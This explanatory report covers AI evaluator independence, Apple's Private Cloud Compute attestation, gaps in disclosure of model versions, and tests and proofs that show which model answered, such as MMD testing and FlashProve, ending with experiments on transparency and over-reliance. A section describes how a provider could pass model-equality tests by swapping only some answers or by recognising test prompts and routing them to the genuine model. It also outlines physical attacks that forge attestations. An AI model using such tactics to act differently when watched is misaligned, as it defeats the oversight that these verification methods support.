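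Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they evaluate. But Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic is paying another of its evaluators, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. The fee is unlikely to matter much to a firm of Accenture's size, but a small evaluator with one or two clients might be reluctant to lose one.

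Gyges's strongest objection is that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has. Unlike a bank, which can't dismiss its supervisor, an AI company can end a voluntary arrangement. Even a government institute can lose access this way. In *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, Kelly (2026) reported in September that neither company would let the UK's AI Security Institute test its new models. Anthropic had declined for the second time in a month.

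Legislation could make access compulsory. In November, Amodei called for a law that would require outside testing and put evaluators inside the leading companies, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in Congress, would make those evaluators government officials. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) reports that the draft has one Republican backer and that most of its measures would not take effect for 18 months.

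Government evaluators would not have to worry about losing a client, but they could come under political pressure. The Commerce Department already has an AI safety division, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, which is supposed to be independent. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office.

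## Apple's Private Cloud Compute

Private Cloud Compute (PCC), which Apple introduced in 2024, handles Apple Intelligence requests that are too demanding for the user's device. Apple Intelligence is the set of AI features on Apple's devices. Apple designed PCC so that an iPhone can check a server's software before sending it any data, whereas outsiders could not confirm that xAI's or X's servers ran the prompts and code those companies had published. In *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026) found that a Mac could proofread a text by itself but sent it to PCC for a summary. The Mac did not show that it had sent the text, and had no setting to prevent it from doing so.

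A messaging app can encrypt a message so that only the recipient can read it, but a model has to read a request to answer it. In principle, a server can compute on encrypted data, but *PCC* (2024), an assessment by the security firm Trail of Bits, noted that this technique could not yet handle large language models. Apple's servers therefore process the user's text unencrypted, and privacy depends on what their software does with it.

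### How the phone checks a server

The check relies on fingerprints, which are short codes computed from a file. If anyone changes even one letter of the file, the fingerprint changes completely. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes the process, which has four main steps:

1. Apple records the fingerprint of each version of its server software in a public log. The log is append-only, so Apple can add entries but can't remove one without outsiders being able to detect it.
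2. When a server starts, its hardware computes the fingerprint of the software it is loading and signs a statement containing it. This statement is the attestation. The hardware also holds a private key that nobody can copy out of it, and shares a matching public key.
3. The phone receives the attestations of a few available servers. It checks that the hardware is genuine and looks for each fingerprint in the log.
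4. The phone encrypts the request with the public keys of the servers that passed, so only those servers can decrypt it.

Suppose the published software deletes each request after answering it and has the fingerprint 7c1e. (Real fingerprints are much longer.) An attacker alters the software on one server to save a copy of each request, which changes its fingerprint to b52f. A user then asks for a summary of an email from her doctor.

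| What the attacker tries | What happens |
|---|---|
| Leaves the attestation alone | The phone doesn't find b52f in the log, so it never encrypts the email for this server |
| Makes the altered software report 7c1e | The hardware computes and signs the fingerprint, so the false report has no valid signature |
| Intercepts the email on its way to another server | The attacker gets scrambled text, because the key is inside the other server |
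| Gets Apple to add b52f to the log | The phone sends the email, but the log entry is permanent and Apple has promised to publish the software |

The last row shows that Apple itself could still run harmful software, though it would leave evidence. Apple promises to publish each version within 90 days of logging its fingerprint, or sooner if an update comes out. Harmful software could therefore run for up to 90 days before researchers could inspect it.

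The same method might have helped with Grok. If the code that added eleven old instructions to Grok's input in July 2025 had been part of an attested image, the update would have changed the image's fingerprint. Researchers could eventually have found the instructions in the published software, although users would have seen the offensive posts long before that.

Apple also tries to stop an attacker who controls one server from using it to spy on a particular person. The phone sends its requests through another company's relay, which hides the phone's IP address, and uses anonymous tokens to show that it is allowed to use the service. The system that offers servers to the phone therefore isn't told whose request it is handling.

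### What researchers can inspect

Apple opened PCC to all researchers on 24 October 2024, according to MacRumors' *Apple Shares Private Cloud Compute Virtual Research Environment, Provides Bounties for Vulnerabilities* (2024). According to Apple's *Security research on Private Cloud Compute*, researchers can download the software images and a detailed security guide, and read the source code of some important components under a licence that limits its use. A virtual test environment lets them run the server software on a Mac, with minor changes and demonstration models. Apple also pays for reports of flaws, up to $1 million for one that lets an attacker take control of a server remotely through a user's request.

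PCC does not have reproducible builds. A compiler turns source code into the binary that a computer runs, and a build is reproducible if anyone who compiles the same source gets an identical binary. Without this, researchers can confirm that a server runs a particular binary, but not that the binary came from the source code they have read. They have to study the binary itself, and Dittmar and colleagues note that Apple's binaries lack the labels that would make them easier to navigate.

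### What researchers have found

The scheme depends on the phone performing the check, and Apple also writes the phone's software. Dittmar and colleagues reverse-engineered that software on a Mac and a research iPhone and confirmed that both use the PCC protocol. But they found faults in how the service handled tokens. A "one-time" token worked between two and five times. Servers also accepted a token with an invalid signature, even though the published source code checks for this. The signature check was apparently switched off, so someone who had read only the source would have wrongly assumed that it was protecting the service.

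These two faults mostly affect Apple's control over who uses PCC, and don't expose what users write. The researchers also found that someone could link requests from the same device, but only with three pieces of information that are available together on the server processing the request. Apple clarified its documentation in response, but did not change the protocol or the checks.

Drinor, a researcher at the security firm Sentry, found a more serious flaw, for which Apple paid $150,000. Sentry's *Beyond Prompt Injection* (2026) explains that the flaw was in the program that prepares a server as it starts. An attacker who could supply that program's configuration could plant files on the server. Drinor used this to send the server's activity logs to another computer. The logs showed which app had made a request and how long the prompt was, among other details, according to Cyber Security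 News' *Apple Private Cloud Compute Flaw Enables Root File Writes*.

The flaw also showed that the attestation covered the installed software but not the changeable files that could affect how it behaved. In the example above, the altered server would still have reported 7c1e, and the phone would have sent it the email.

The attack required access that few people would have. Apple's description in MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), the official record of the flaw, refers to an attacker "in a privileged network position". Drinor tested the attack only in the virtual environment, and Apple has since fixed the flaw. Apple's openness helped, since Drinor found the flaw with Apple's own research tools. The published source code also showed that a function that could have blocked the attack by validating the configuration was empty.

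PCC protects only the requests that go to it. In *AppleStorm*, a talk at the Black Hat security conference, Magid (2025) reported that Siri sent data including location and messages to Apple servers outside PCC. Users who had heard about PCC could easily have assumed that it covered everything they asked Siri.

### The move to Google's data centres

Apple originally ran PCC only on servers with its own chips, in its own data centres. On 8 June 2026 it announced that some of PCC would run on Google's servers. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* says that the company's new models draw on the technology behind Google's Gemini, and that the most demanding tasks, such as complex reasoning, run on NVIDIA chips in Google Cloud. Apple still uses its own servers as well. InfoQ (2026) notes that the companies have not disclosed how much capacity Google provides or in which regions.

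Google's servers lack the security processor, built into Apple's chips, that guards the keys on Apple's own servers. They instead use confidential computing, which is hardware that isolates a program and its data from the rest of the machine. The main parts are Intel's version (TDX), a similar feature in NVIDIA's chips, and Google's Titan security chip. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) explains how Intel's and NVIDIA's parts generally work together. Each produces a signed statement, and the NVIDIA chip releases its session keys only after both statements pass the check.

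Apple still has to approve all the software, and its devices won't send data to a server running anything else. Apple also keeps an append-only record of the Google hardware in use. For components that an attacker could use to steal data, hardware from at least two independent vendors must attest to the software. Users now depend on Intel, NVIDIA and Google as well as Apple, but for those components a failure at one vendor should not be enough to make a device trust a server running unapproved software.

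flyingpenguin's *Apple WWDC Announces Privacy Leap Off a Cliff*, a critical blog post, objects that Apple repeated its old privacy promise after replacing the hardware behind it. It also complains about the lack of reproducible builds, though this was already a problem on Apple's own servers. Apple did not have all the protections ready at the start and planned to add them during a preview over the summer. It promised to publish the software for these servers too, and to update its security guide later in 2026.

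Apple's head of security engineering, Ivan Krstić, seems to share some of the doubts about the new hardware. Converge Digest's *Apple Extends Private Cloud Compute Beyond Apple Data Centers* (2026) reports that Apple considers confidential computing insufficient unless a company combines it with public logs, anonymous requests and supply-chain checks.

### What an attestation does not prove

*AMD SEV-SNP* (2026), an introduction to another chipmaker's version of the technology, states the main limitation: "Attestation proves what code was loaded, not that the code is correct." A fingerprint in Apple's log shows that Apple released the software, but not that anyone has examined it. The software with Drinor's flaw would have passed the phone's check until Apple replaced it.

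Attestation also can't show that a model gives good answers. When Dittmar and colleagues tested Apple's model on standard benchmarks between December 2025 and March 2026, it was less accurate than most competitors. On some questions, often in engineering, physics or chemistry, it fell into an endless loop of reasoning. In half of these cases, the researchers waited more than 22 seconds and got no answer. Apple has introduced new models since then, but a phone's attestation check would have accepted the old one.

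Apple also commissions outside audits of how it sets up and protects the servers, and publishes a new report every quarter. Apple states that the auditor gives no assurance about its AI services.

An attestation is also only as trustworthy as the hardware that signs it. A commenter quoted by InfoQ (2025) pointed out that the manufacturer holds the keys and could share access, willingly or under coercion. Users and most researchers can't check whether this has happened.

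### Physical attacks

Since 2025, researchers have shown that someone with physical access to a server can defeat this kind of protection on Intel's and AMD's chips. *TEE Anchor* (2026) describes two attacks from 2025, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which both place a small device between a server's memory and the slot it plugs into. They exploit the fact that the chips always encrypt the same data in the same memory location the same way. According to the trade publication SC Media, TEE.fail could extract the keys used to sign attestations, and neither Intel nor AMD planned to fix the problem. An attacker with such a key could sign a statement that an altered server was running approved software.

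*DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, September 2026) describes a device, built from about $159 worth of parts, that makes a server's memory silently ignore some updates, so the processor reads old data as if it were new. The researchers used it against Intel's TDX to forge an attestation, so that a program with a hidden backdoor passed as a trusted one. Apple's servers in Google Cloud also rely on TDX, but the researchers did not attack PCC itself. Apple's requirement for a second vendor's hardware might stop such a forgery, though a test would be reassuring.

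Attackers also need physical access to the machine, which *TEE Anchor* notes is harder to get in a well-guarded data centre. De Meulemeester and colleagues reply that a technician could install the device, someone could plant it during delivery, or the authorities could demand access. These attacks should worry few users who fear only remote hackers, but they are a bigger problem for users who don't trust the company running the data centre, and confidential computing is largely meant to protect those users.

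### Similar work at Google, Meta and Anthropic

Google introduced a similar service, Private AI Compute, in November 2025. According to Google's *Private AI Compute*, the service runs Gemini models on the company's own chips and uses attestation and encryption to connect users' devices to them. Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review selected parts of the service. In the firm's report, Anderson, Bakos Lang and colleagues (2025) put the review of the overall design at 21 person-days. Their findings are useful, but a short commissioned review can't replace continuing access for anyone who wants to inspect the system.

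Meta's Private Processing does a similar job for AI features in WhatsApp. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reported in July on a weakness that affected it. Muhammad Usama Sardar, a researcher at TU Dresden, and colleagues showed that an attacker could let a device check a genuine server and then divert its connection to a compromised one, so that the attestation was true but described a different machine from the one that received the data. The researchers tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a connection, and none prevented this.

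Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* describes a design that would protect both users' data and the model's weights. In this design, a small program called a loader decrypts the data and passes it to the chips that run the model. A separate key server checks the loader's attestation before giving it the decryption keys. The loader runs only code that several engineers have reviewed.

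The key server checks the software, rather than the user's device as in Apple's system. If Anthropic ran the key server, users would have to trust Anthropic to check its own software, though the company says it is exploring key servers run by others. Anthropic relies on its cloud providers for physical security and describes the work as early research.

Model size is another obstacle. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of more than 100 researchers and engineers, says that current confidential computing is typically impractical for the most powerful models, whose weights take up several terabytes. It also says that Anthropic has committed to a prototype for signing a model's outputs so that others can trace them to a particular set of weights.

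## Checking which model answered

Apple built Private Cloud Compute so that a phone can check a server's software, but most AI services offer users nothing comparable. Users see a model's name and have to trust that it is accurate. In August 2026 Abraham and Bucknall published the Silent Updates Scorecard, which measures how much outsiders can find out about the model behind the name. It covers nine companies that sell access to their own models through an API, and seven hosts, which are cloud services that run models from several companies.

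The scorecard has 29 questions for the model makers. They cover, for example, whether customers can choose an exact version that will not change, whether the company announces changes in behaviour, and whether its safety report names the version it tested. The nine companies averaged 16.4 points out of 37. OpenAI scored highest, with 23, and Meta lowest, with 8. No company published enough for an outsider to connect the model it serves to the one in its safety report.

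Seven of the nine companies publish numerical results from safety tests, and six compare each version with earlier ones, but outsiders lack a link between those results and the running service. For example, OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5 gives results for "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while developers can request "gpt-5-2025-08-07". The report doesn't say which dated version produced the results. Anthropic came closest to providing the link by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it tested the final released version. However, some of the report's figures on dangerous abilities are the highest from several internal versions, including ones without safeguards, so they probably overstate the danger of the released model.

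One person did all the scoring, using public documents and ordinary API access. A co-author checked whether the evidence supported each score but did not score the companies independently, so a second rater might have ranked them somewhat differently. The finding that nobody provides the link is more reliable than the ranking because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples. They also stress that a low score reflects missing disclosure and is not evidence of misconduct.

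### One name, many versions

A model's name can stay the same while the model changes. All nine companies offer names that identify a version, but many also offer aliases, which are names that the company can redirect to a newer model. DeepSeek's alias "deepseek-chat" went through ten documented releases in 19 months, so developers who used it throughout would have had their model replaced repeatedly without changing their code. Only two of the nine companies publish a list of which version each alias currently points to, and none of the seven that also run a chatbot discloses exactly which version it uses.

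Eight companies keep a public record of changes. These records cover new models and prices well, but only three or four companies (the paper gives both figures) describe changes in how existing models behave, and only two flag changes that affect safety.

The same model can also differ from one host to another. Together AI discloses that it runs OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit format, which saves memory by storing the weights less precisely. Groq runs the same model without disclosing the precision. Microsoft's Azure adds content filters to GPT-5 that OpenAI's own API does not have. A customer who switches hosts may therefore get different answers from a model with the same name.

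The host Replicate labels each version of a model with a fingerprint of its contents and keeps older versions available. An evaluator who notes the fingerprint can later request the same version. This is the best arrangement Abraham and Bucknall found, and it shows that hosts could easily disclose more. But Replicate itself reports the fingerprint, so customers still have to trust that the labeled version is the one that ran.

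Abraham and Bucknall propose requiring companies to log any change to components such as system prompts, filters and routing, update their documents when a model's behaviour drifts past some threshold, and repeat their safety tests when its abilities change substantially. They accept that companies could tune their models to whatever tests define the thresholds. Such rules would help most with changes that companies make openly or carelessly, but would do little about a company that lied, because outsiders would still need a way to detect the lie.

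### Testing a service from outside

One way to check which model answered is to compare the service's answers with those of a trusted copy of the model it claims to use. If the model is open-weight, a tester can download the weights and run it on her own machine. She can then send the same prompts to both many times and work out whether the two sets of answers could plausibly have come from one model. She needs many answers because language models usually choose each word partly at random, so the same model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

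Gao, Liang and Guestrin developed this approach in *Model Equality Testing* (2024). They use a measure called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), which compares how similar answers are between the two sets with how similar they are within each set. Squared, it is

MMD² = E[k(x, x′)] + E[k(y, y′)] − 2 E[k(x, y)]

Here x and x′ are two random answers from the trusted copy, y and y′ are two from the service, and E is the average over many such pairs. The function k, called a kernel, scores how alike two answers are. Gao and colleagues used a kernel that counts the positions where two answers match. If both sets come from the same model, answers match as often across the sets as within them, and the three terms cancel out.

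Suppose a prompt asks for a colour and the only answers are "red" and "blue". Let k be 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. The trusted copy answers "red" 60% of the time, and the service does so 30% of the time.

| Pair of answers | Chance of a match |
|---|---|
| Both from the trusted copy | 0.6² + 0.4² = 0.52 |
| Both from the service | 0.3² + 0.7² = 0.58 |
| One from each | 0.6 × 0.3 + 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.46 |

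The squared MMD is 0.52 + 0.58 − 2 × 0.46 = 0.18. It would have been zero if the service had also answered "red" 60% of the time.

A tester has only a limited number of answers, so the calculated MMD is rarely zero even for identical models. To allow for this, she can shuffle all the answers together, split them into two random groups and calculate the MMD again. After thousands of shuffles, she knows how large a value chance alone produces. If the original value is larger than 95% of the shuffled ones, she concludes that the models differ, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm.

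Gao and colleagues tried the test on models they had deliberately altered, for instance by reducing the precision of the weights or by further training. With an average of only ten answers per prompt, it detected the typical alteration 77.4% of the time. They then tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Eleven gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta released.

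The eleven companies weren't necessarily cheating. A host might have reduced the precision to save money, added a system prompt, or made a mistake in setting up the model. The test also can't show whether the altered model is worse. But customers who paid for a Llama model would probably want to know if they were getting a modified one, and they can use the test to find out without the host's help.

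Six of the nine companies on the scorecard also have terms restricting benchmarking or competitive use that could discourage independent testing. Cohere explicitly forbids benchmarking, although it scored 22 points, just behind OpenAI. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Mistral and xAI have broader rules against using their services to build competing products, which a company could try to apply to a tester. In July 2025 Anthropic cut off OpenAI's access to Claude under such a rule, and press reports at the time listed benchmarking among its concerns. An academic is less likely to be treated as a competitor, but might still be deterred by the risk. Abraham and Bucknall therefore also propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or oversight.

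### How a provider could pass the test anyway

A provider that knows about these tests can evade them in several ways. The simplest is to swap only some of the answers. Suppose the service in the colour example sends 10% of requests to the cheaper model and the rest to the model it advertises. It then answers "red" 57% of the time instead of 60%. This 3-point difference is a tenth of the earlier one, but because the formula squares differences, the squared MMD falls a hundredfold, from 0.18 to 0.0018. The tester would need roughly a hundred times as many answers to detect the swap.

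A provider could also try to recognise the tests and send them to the genuine model. Someone who sends the same odd prompt ten times in a row doesn't look like an ordinary customer. Cai, Shi, Zhao and Song examined both tricks in their 2025 paper *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* and concluded that methods relying only on the text of the answers are weak against them.

Later methods get more information from each request. *DiFR* (2025) describes a 2025 test by Zhu and colleagues that needs only one answer per prompt from the service. The tester generates about 100 answers to the same prompt with a trusted copy of the model, then ranks these and the service's answer by how likely the trusted copy would be to produce each one. If the models are the same, the service's answer is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking, so if its answers keep landing near the bottom, the models probably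 differ. Because the tester doesn't have to repeat prompts, the requests can look like normal traffic.

*DiFR* goes further by removing most of the randomness. A computer makes its "random" choices from a starting number called a seed. If the provider and the tester use the same seed, the trusted copy should almost always choose the same words as the service, except where tiny rounding differences between machines change a choice. This makes it hard for a provider to swap the model without being detected. The method reliably detected a reduction to 4-bit precision within 300 tokens (the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes), but the provider has to cooperate by using an agreed seed.

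All these tests need a trusted copy of the model, and nobody outside Anthropic or OpenAI has one for Claude or GPT. Outsiders can still check whether a closed model has changed since they last looked. In two papers from 2026, Chauvin and colleagues developed cheap ways to do this. One tracks the probabilities a service reports for the first token of its answer. The other works without those probabilities, by finding prompts for which two tokens are almost equally likely, so that even a small change to the model can change which one it outputs. These methods could help a developer who suspects that a service has deteriorated, but they can't show that the company was serving the model it advertised in the first place.

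### Evidence supplied by the provider

Providers can make checking easier by supplying evidence with their answers. *TOPLOC* has the provider send a compact fingerprint of the model's internal activity, which someone with the weights can compare with their own run. The method tolerates small differences between chip types, and in its developers' experiments it detected every change of model, prompt or precision with no false alarms. It would suit a customer renting an open-weight model, but for a closed model only the company or someone it trusts with the weights could do the comparison.

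Cryptography can remove the need to share the weights. A zero-knowledge proof can convince someone, without revealing anything else, that a particular set of secret weights produced a particular answer. Researchers had built such systems for language models, including one for a DeepSeek model described in *Zero-Knowledge Proof Based Verifiable Inference of Models* (2025), but these systems were far too slow for everyday use.

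Some researchers have therefore looked for methods that need less computation but give weaker guarantees than a full proof. In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026), the provider commits to a record of the whole computation and then reveals a few randomly chosen parts. This is much faster than a full proof, but it can miss an error in the parts that stay hidden. *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) is for services that already use cryptography to hide a customer's prompt from the provider, and it reuses that protection to check the answer. Its method was about 15 times faster than the best zero-knowledge method on one pass through a small Llama model.

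### How FlashProve works

Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026), published on 2 November, introduced FlashProve, a prototype that produces full zero-knowledge proofs much faster than earlier systems. Anthropic built it with researchers at EPFL, MIT and the cryptography company StarkWare, and released the code for anyone to use. It works in four steps:

1. The provider publishes a commitment, a short fingerprint that binds it to one exact set of weights without revealing them.
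2. The model answers the user's request in the normal way.
3. The provider uses the weights, the request and the answer to compute a proof that the committed model produced this answer.
4. The user's computer checks the proof against the commitment. It needs neither the weights nor a specialised AI chip.

If the provider used a cheaper model in step 2, it can't produce a valid proof in step 3, because the answer doesn't follow from the committed weights. It also can't switch to a commitment for the cheaper model, because it published the original one in advance. Unlike Apple's attestation, the proof doesn't require trusting a chipmaker.

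A laptop can check work that took a large AI chip to do. A much simpler check, which the mathematician Rūsiņš Freivalds published in 1977, shows how. Most of the computation in a language model consists of multiplying large grids of numbers. Suppose the provider claims that grid A times grid B equals grid C. The user picks a random column of numbers, r, multiplies B by r and then A by the result, and compares this with C times r. The two always match if C is correct and almost never match if it is wrong. For grids with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns, multiplying A by B the ordinary way takes 125 billion small multiplications, while the check takes about 75 million.

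In this example the user can see all three grids. FlashProve's task is harder because the user can't see the weights, so the proof has to show that the numbers behind the commitment pass checks of this general kind without revealing anything about them. If the provider could choose the random numbers used in the checks, it could look for ones that let a wrong result through, so in an interactive proof the user sends them, one round at a time. According to *Anthropic Releases FlashProve* (Razzaq, 2026), FlashProve converts an interactive proof into a single file by using hash functions, which also produce fingerprints. In conversions of this kind, the random numbers come from fingerprints of what the provider has already written, so the provider can't choose them freely.

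Anyone can check a proof later if it is a single file. Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic працює над системою для підтвердження ідентичності моделей штучного інтелекту*, describes some uses that Anthropic's researchers had in mind. A software developer who says that an advanced cybersecurity model checked her program could prove that the report came from that model. Proofs could also reveal that a company secretly used a more expensive model to improve its test scores.

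### What it costs

Anthropic tested FlashProve on Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model from Meta with 400 billion weights. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model, so it uses only about 17 billion of those weights for each token, and the prover's work depends mainly on that smaller number. The main figures come from Razzaq and from Pogorelec (2026), *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models*.

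| Task | Cost for Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|
| Making the commitment | About 39 minutes, once for about 16 million requests |
| Proving answers | About 110 tokens a second on one Nvidia H100 chip, in batches of 24 requests |
| Proving one request at a time | About 17 tokens a second |
| Extra computing | 70 to 95 times the normal GPU time |
| Size of a proof | About 19 MB for a request of 1,024 tokens |
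| Checking a proof | About 17 seconds on an ordinary processor |

According to *Anthropic's FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026), the only earlier proof of an answer from this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. FlashProve can prove a single request of that length in about a minute. It makes the proof after the model has answered, so users can read the answer right away. Still, few users would wait a minute to have every answer proved, and no provider would willingly multiply its computing bill by 70.

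The range of 70 to 95 comes from two comparisons Anthropic made with vLLM, a widely used program for running models, on eight H100 chips. Proving took about 72 times as much GPU time per batch as vLLM did, and about 94 times as much when vLLM ran at its highest tested load, because a busy chip spends less time on each answer.

### What a proof does not cover

FlashProve can handle at most 1,024 tokens per request, or about 4,000 characters of English, including the text that the model reads. Anthropic's published system prompt for Claude Fable 5.2 is about eight times that length, so it would exceed the limit on its own. The prototype could handle a short question sent through an API, but not an ordinary conversation in the Claude app or a coding agent's session.

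Another difficulty is that these proofs work with whole numbers, whereas models normally calculate with decimals. Anthropic used a public version of Maverick with 4-bit weights, while the vLLM comparison used an 8-bit version. Small rounding differences can change which of two nearly tied words a model picks. A provider would probably have to serve customers with the exact version used in its proofs, or some answers might fail the check even if the provider was honest.

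A proof system also has to deal with the random choice of words. If the provider controls the random numbers, it can generate several answers with the committed model and send the one it prefers, which would still be a genuine answer from that model. For instance, a company could favour answers that mention its own products. An agreed seed, as in *DiFR*, would prevent this.

The commitment covers only the weights, so the stray instructions in Grok's input and the word cap in Claude Code's prompt would not have affected it. A proof could reveal such a change only if the user could compare the model's full input with the intended input, which most companies do not show.

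A commitment could supply the link that Abraham and Bucknall found missing between test results and the model customers use. An evaluator could ask for proofs while testing a model and publish the commitment with the results. Customers whose answers came with proofs for the same commitment would then know that the results applied to their model. Regulators could use the same method to check that a company was serving only approved models. Like an attestation, though, a commitment doesn't show whether the model is any good.

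All of this depends on the software being correct. Claude helped write FlashProve, and because Claude's choices can be hard to review, the team proved the main security properties in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. They also wrote a slow version of the checking program in Lean, and it gave the same result as the fast version on every test proof. But Pogorelec reports that the team does not guarantee that the paper, the Lean proofs and the running code all describe the same system, so people still have to compare them by hand.

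The program that creates the proofs has no such formal backing. This matters more to the provider than to users, because a fault in that program could leak information about the weights but couldn't get a false proof past a correct checking program. The risk of a leak may be one reason for AI companies to be cautious. According to Сизов, neither Anthropic nor any other lab has plans to deploy FlashProve, and Anthropic describes the work as "intermediate progress".

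### Checking a random sample

A provider would not have to prove every answer. Suppose a reseller secretly uses a cheaper model for 10% of its answers, and a customer picks 30 answers at random and asks for proofs of them. Each answer has a 90% chance of being genuine, so the chance that all 30 are genuine is 0.9³⁰, or about 4%. The chance of catching at least one swapped answer is therefore

1 − 0.9³⁰ ≈ 96%

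This kind of partial swapping is hard to detect with the MMD test. The customer doesn't need a trusted copy of the model either, and a failed proof shows which answer did not come from the committed weights.

Rarer swaps require more checks:

| Share of answers swapped | 30 checks | 300 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 96% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 26% | 95% | over 99.9% |
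| 0.1% | 3% | 26% | 95% |

A provider that swaps only one answer in a thousand is hard to catch, but it saves very little money. Sampling works much less well against an attacker who tampers with a single important answer, for example to insert a flaw into one company's code. The company would have to ask for a proof of that specific answer.

At FlashProve's speed, one H100 chip would take about five minutes to produce 30 proofs of full-length requests. The customer would download about 560 MB and spend eight or nine minutes checking the proofs. If a provider proved one answer in every thousand, its GPU time would rise by only 7% to 9.5%. At that rate, a business would get 30 proofs after receiving 30,000 answers, while someone who asks a chatbot a few questions a day would wait decades for the same number. Such users could pool their results, though a provider that treated some customers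 worse than others might still go undetected.

The calculation assumes that the provider can't foresee which answers the customer will check. If it could, it would be able to use the genuine model for those answers and the cheap one for the rest, and every proof would be valid. The customer should therefore choose at random, and only after receiving the answers. FlashProve allows this because it creates proofs afterwards, as long as the provider keeps the data needed to reconstruct the request. A missing proof also has to count as a failure, or the provider could blame a technical fault whenever the customer picked an answer from the cheap model.

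The sample also has to come from all the answers the customer cares about. A reseller might use the cheaper model only in the evening, when its servers are busy, and a customer who checked 30 answers from the morning would find nothing wrong.

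## Experiments on whether transparency reduces over-trust

A published prompt, a leaked program or a proof may give people a reason to doubt an AI system, but it protects them from the system's mistakes only if they then accept fewer of those mistakes. Researchers were testing whether transparency has this effect before ChatGPT existed. In most of their experiments, they gave people explanations of individual answers, and they very rarely showed them the kind of material that companies publish or leak.

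### Counting accepted mistakes

Researchers usually measure over-reliance as the share of an AI's wrong answers that people accept, as Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) do in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*. Under-reliance is the share of right answers that people reject. A disclosure that makes people warier will tend to lower over-reliance and raise under-reliance, so a study that reports only one can mislead.

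In a hypothetical example, a user gets 100 yes-or-no answers from an AI, and 80 of them are right. When she rejects an answer, she goes with the opposite one, so rejecting a wrong answer gives her the right one. Then the company publishes the AI's system prompt, and something she reads in it makes her more suspicious.

| | Before disclosure | After disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers she accepts, out of 80 | 78 | 66 |
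| Wrong answers she accepts, out of 20 | 16 | 13 |
| Over-reliance | 16/20 = 80% | 13/20 = 65% |
| Under-reliance | 2/80 = 2.5% | 14/80 = 17.5% |
| Correct outcomes | 78 + 4 = 82 | 66 + 7 = 73 |

The disclosure has lowered her trust without helping her tell right answers from wrong ones. Her over-reliance has fallen by 15 percentage points, but she gets nine more questions wrong. She now rejects 15 more answers, and 12 of those are right. Since four in five of the AI's answers are right, she would have done about as well by rejecting 15 answers at random. She would have done better by accepting everything, which would have given her 80 correct outcomes.

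Ha, Monadjemi and Ottley (2024), in *Guided By AI*, instead define over-reliance as the share of accepted suggestions that were wrong. By that definition, the example user's over-reliance barely falls, from 17.0% (16 of 94) to 16.5% (13 of 79).

Other studies only ask people how much they trust a system. People do seem to rely on a system more when they trust it more, whether its advice is right or wrong. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026), doctors made a diagnosis, saw a simulated AI's advice and then decided whether to change their minds. When their trust was high, they switched to 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of its correct diagnoses, compared with 40% otherwise. The study had only 20 doctors per condition, and the researchers did not assign trust at random. Doctors who are unsure of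 their own knowledge, for example, might both trust the AI more and switch more often.

### Experiments with earlier systems

The most direct test of full transparency used a model simple enough to fit on a screen. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments in which a total of 3,800 people estimated apartment prices with a model's help. The model multiplied facts about an apartment, such as its floor area, by fixed amounts and added up the results. One version used two facts and another used eight. Everyone saw the model's prediction, but only some people also saw the whole formula. For a given apartment and version, both groups saw the same prediction, so they differed only in whether they could see how the model had reached it.

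The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a comparison group without any model. One invented test apartment had one bedroom and three bathrooms. The model's formula added $350,000 for every bathroom, so its price was far too high. People who could see the formula, and therefore the cause of the error, still stayed closer to the inflated price than people who couldn't. The published statistics imply that seeing the formula explained only about 1% of the variation in how far people moved from the model's price. The effect appeared again in a second experiment with 750 people and more typical American prices, where it explained about 3%.

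Seeing the two-fact formula helped people predict the model's prices. But they didn't follow the model any more closely on ordinary apartments, where people would on average have done better by accepting its price. People who saw the eight-fact formula made the least accurate estimates of everyone who had a model.

The other two experiments suggest an explanation. In the third, people estimated every price before they learned about the model, and those who then saw the formula corrected the model's mistakes better than those who saw it in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some people also saw a note saying that an apartment was unusual, and the disadvantage of seeing the formula essentially disappeared. The researchers suspect that the formula overloaded people with information, so they didn't notice that the apartment was unusual.

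Vasconcelos and colleagues argued that people skip checking an AI's answer when checking takes about as much work as doing the task themselves, and that most earlier experiments had tested explanations that left checking about that hard. To vary the effort, they had people find the correct exit from a maze with the help of a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. Some people also saw the AI's route drawn as a line on the maze, which ran through a wall when the AI was wrong.

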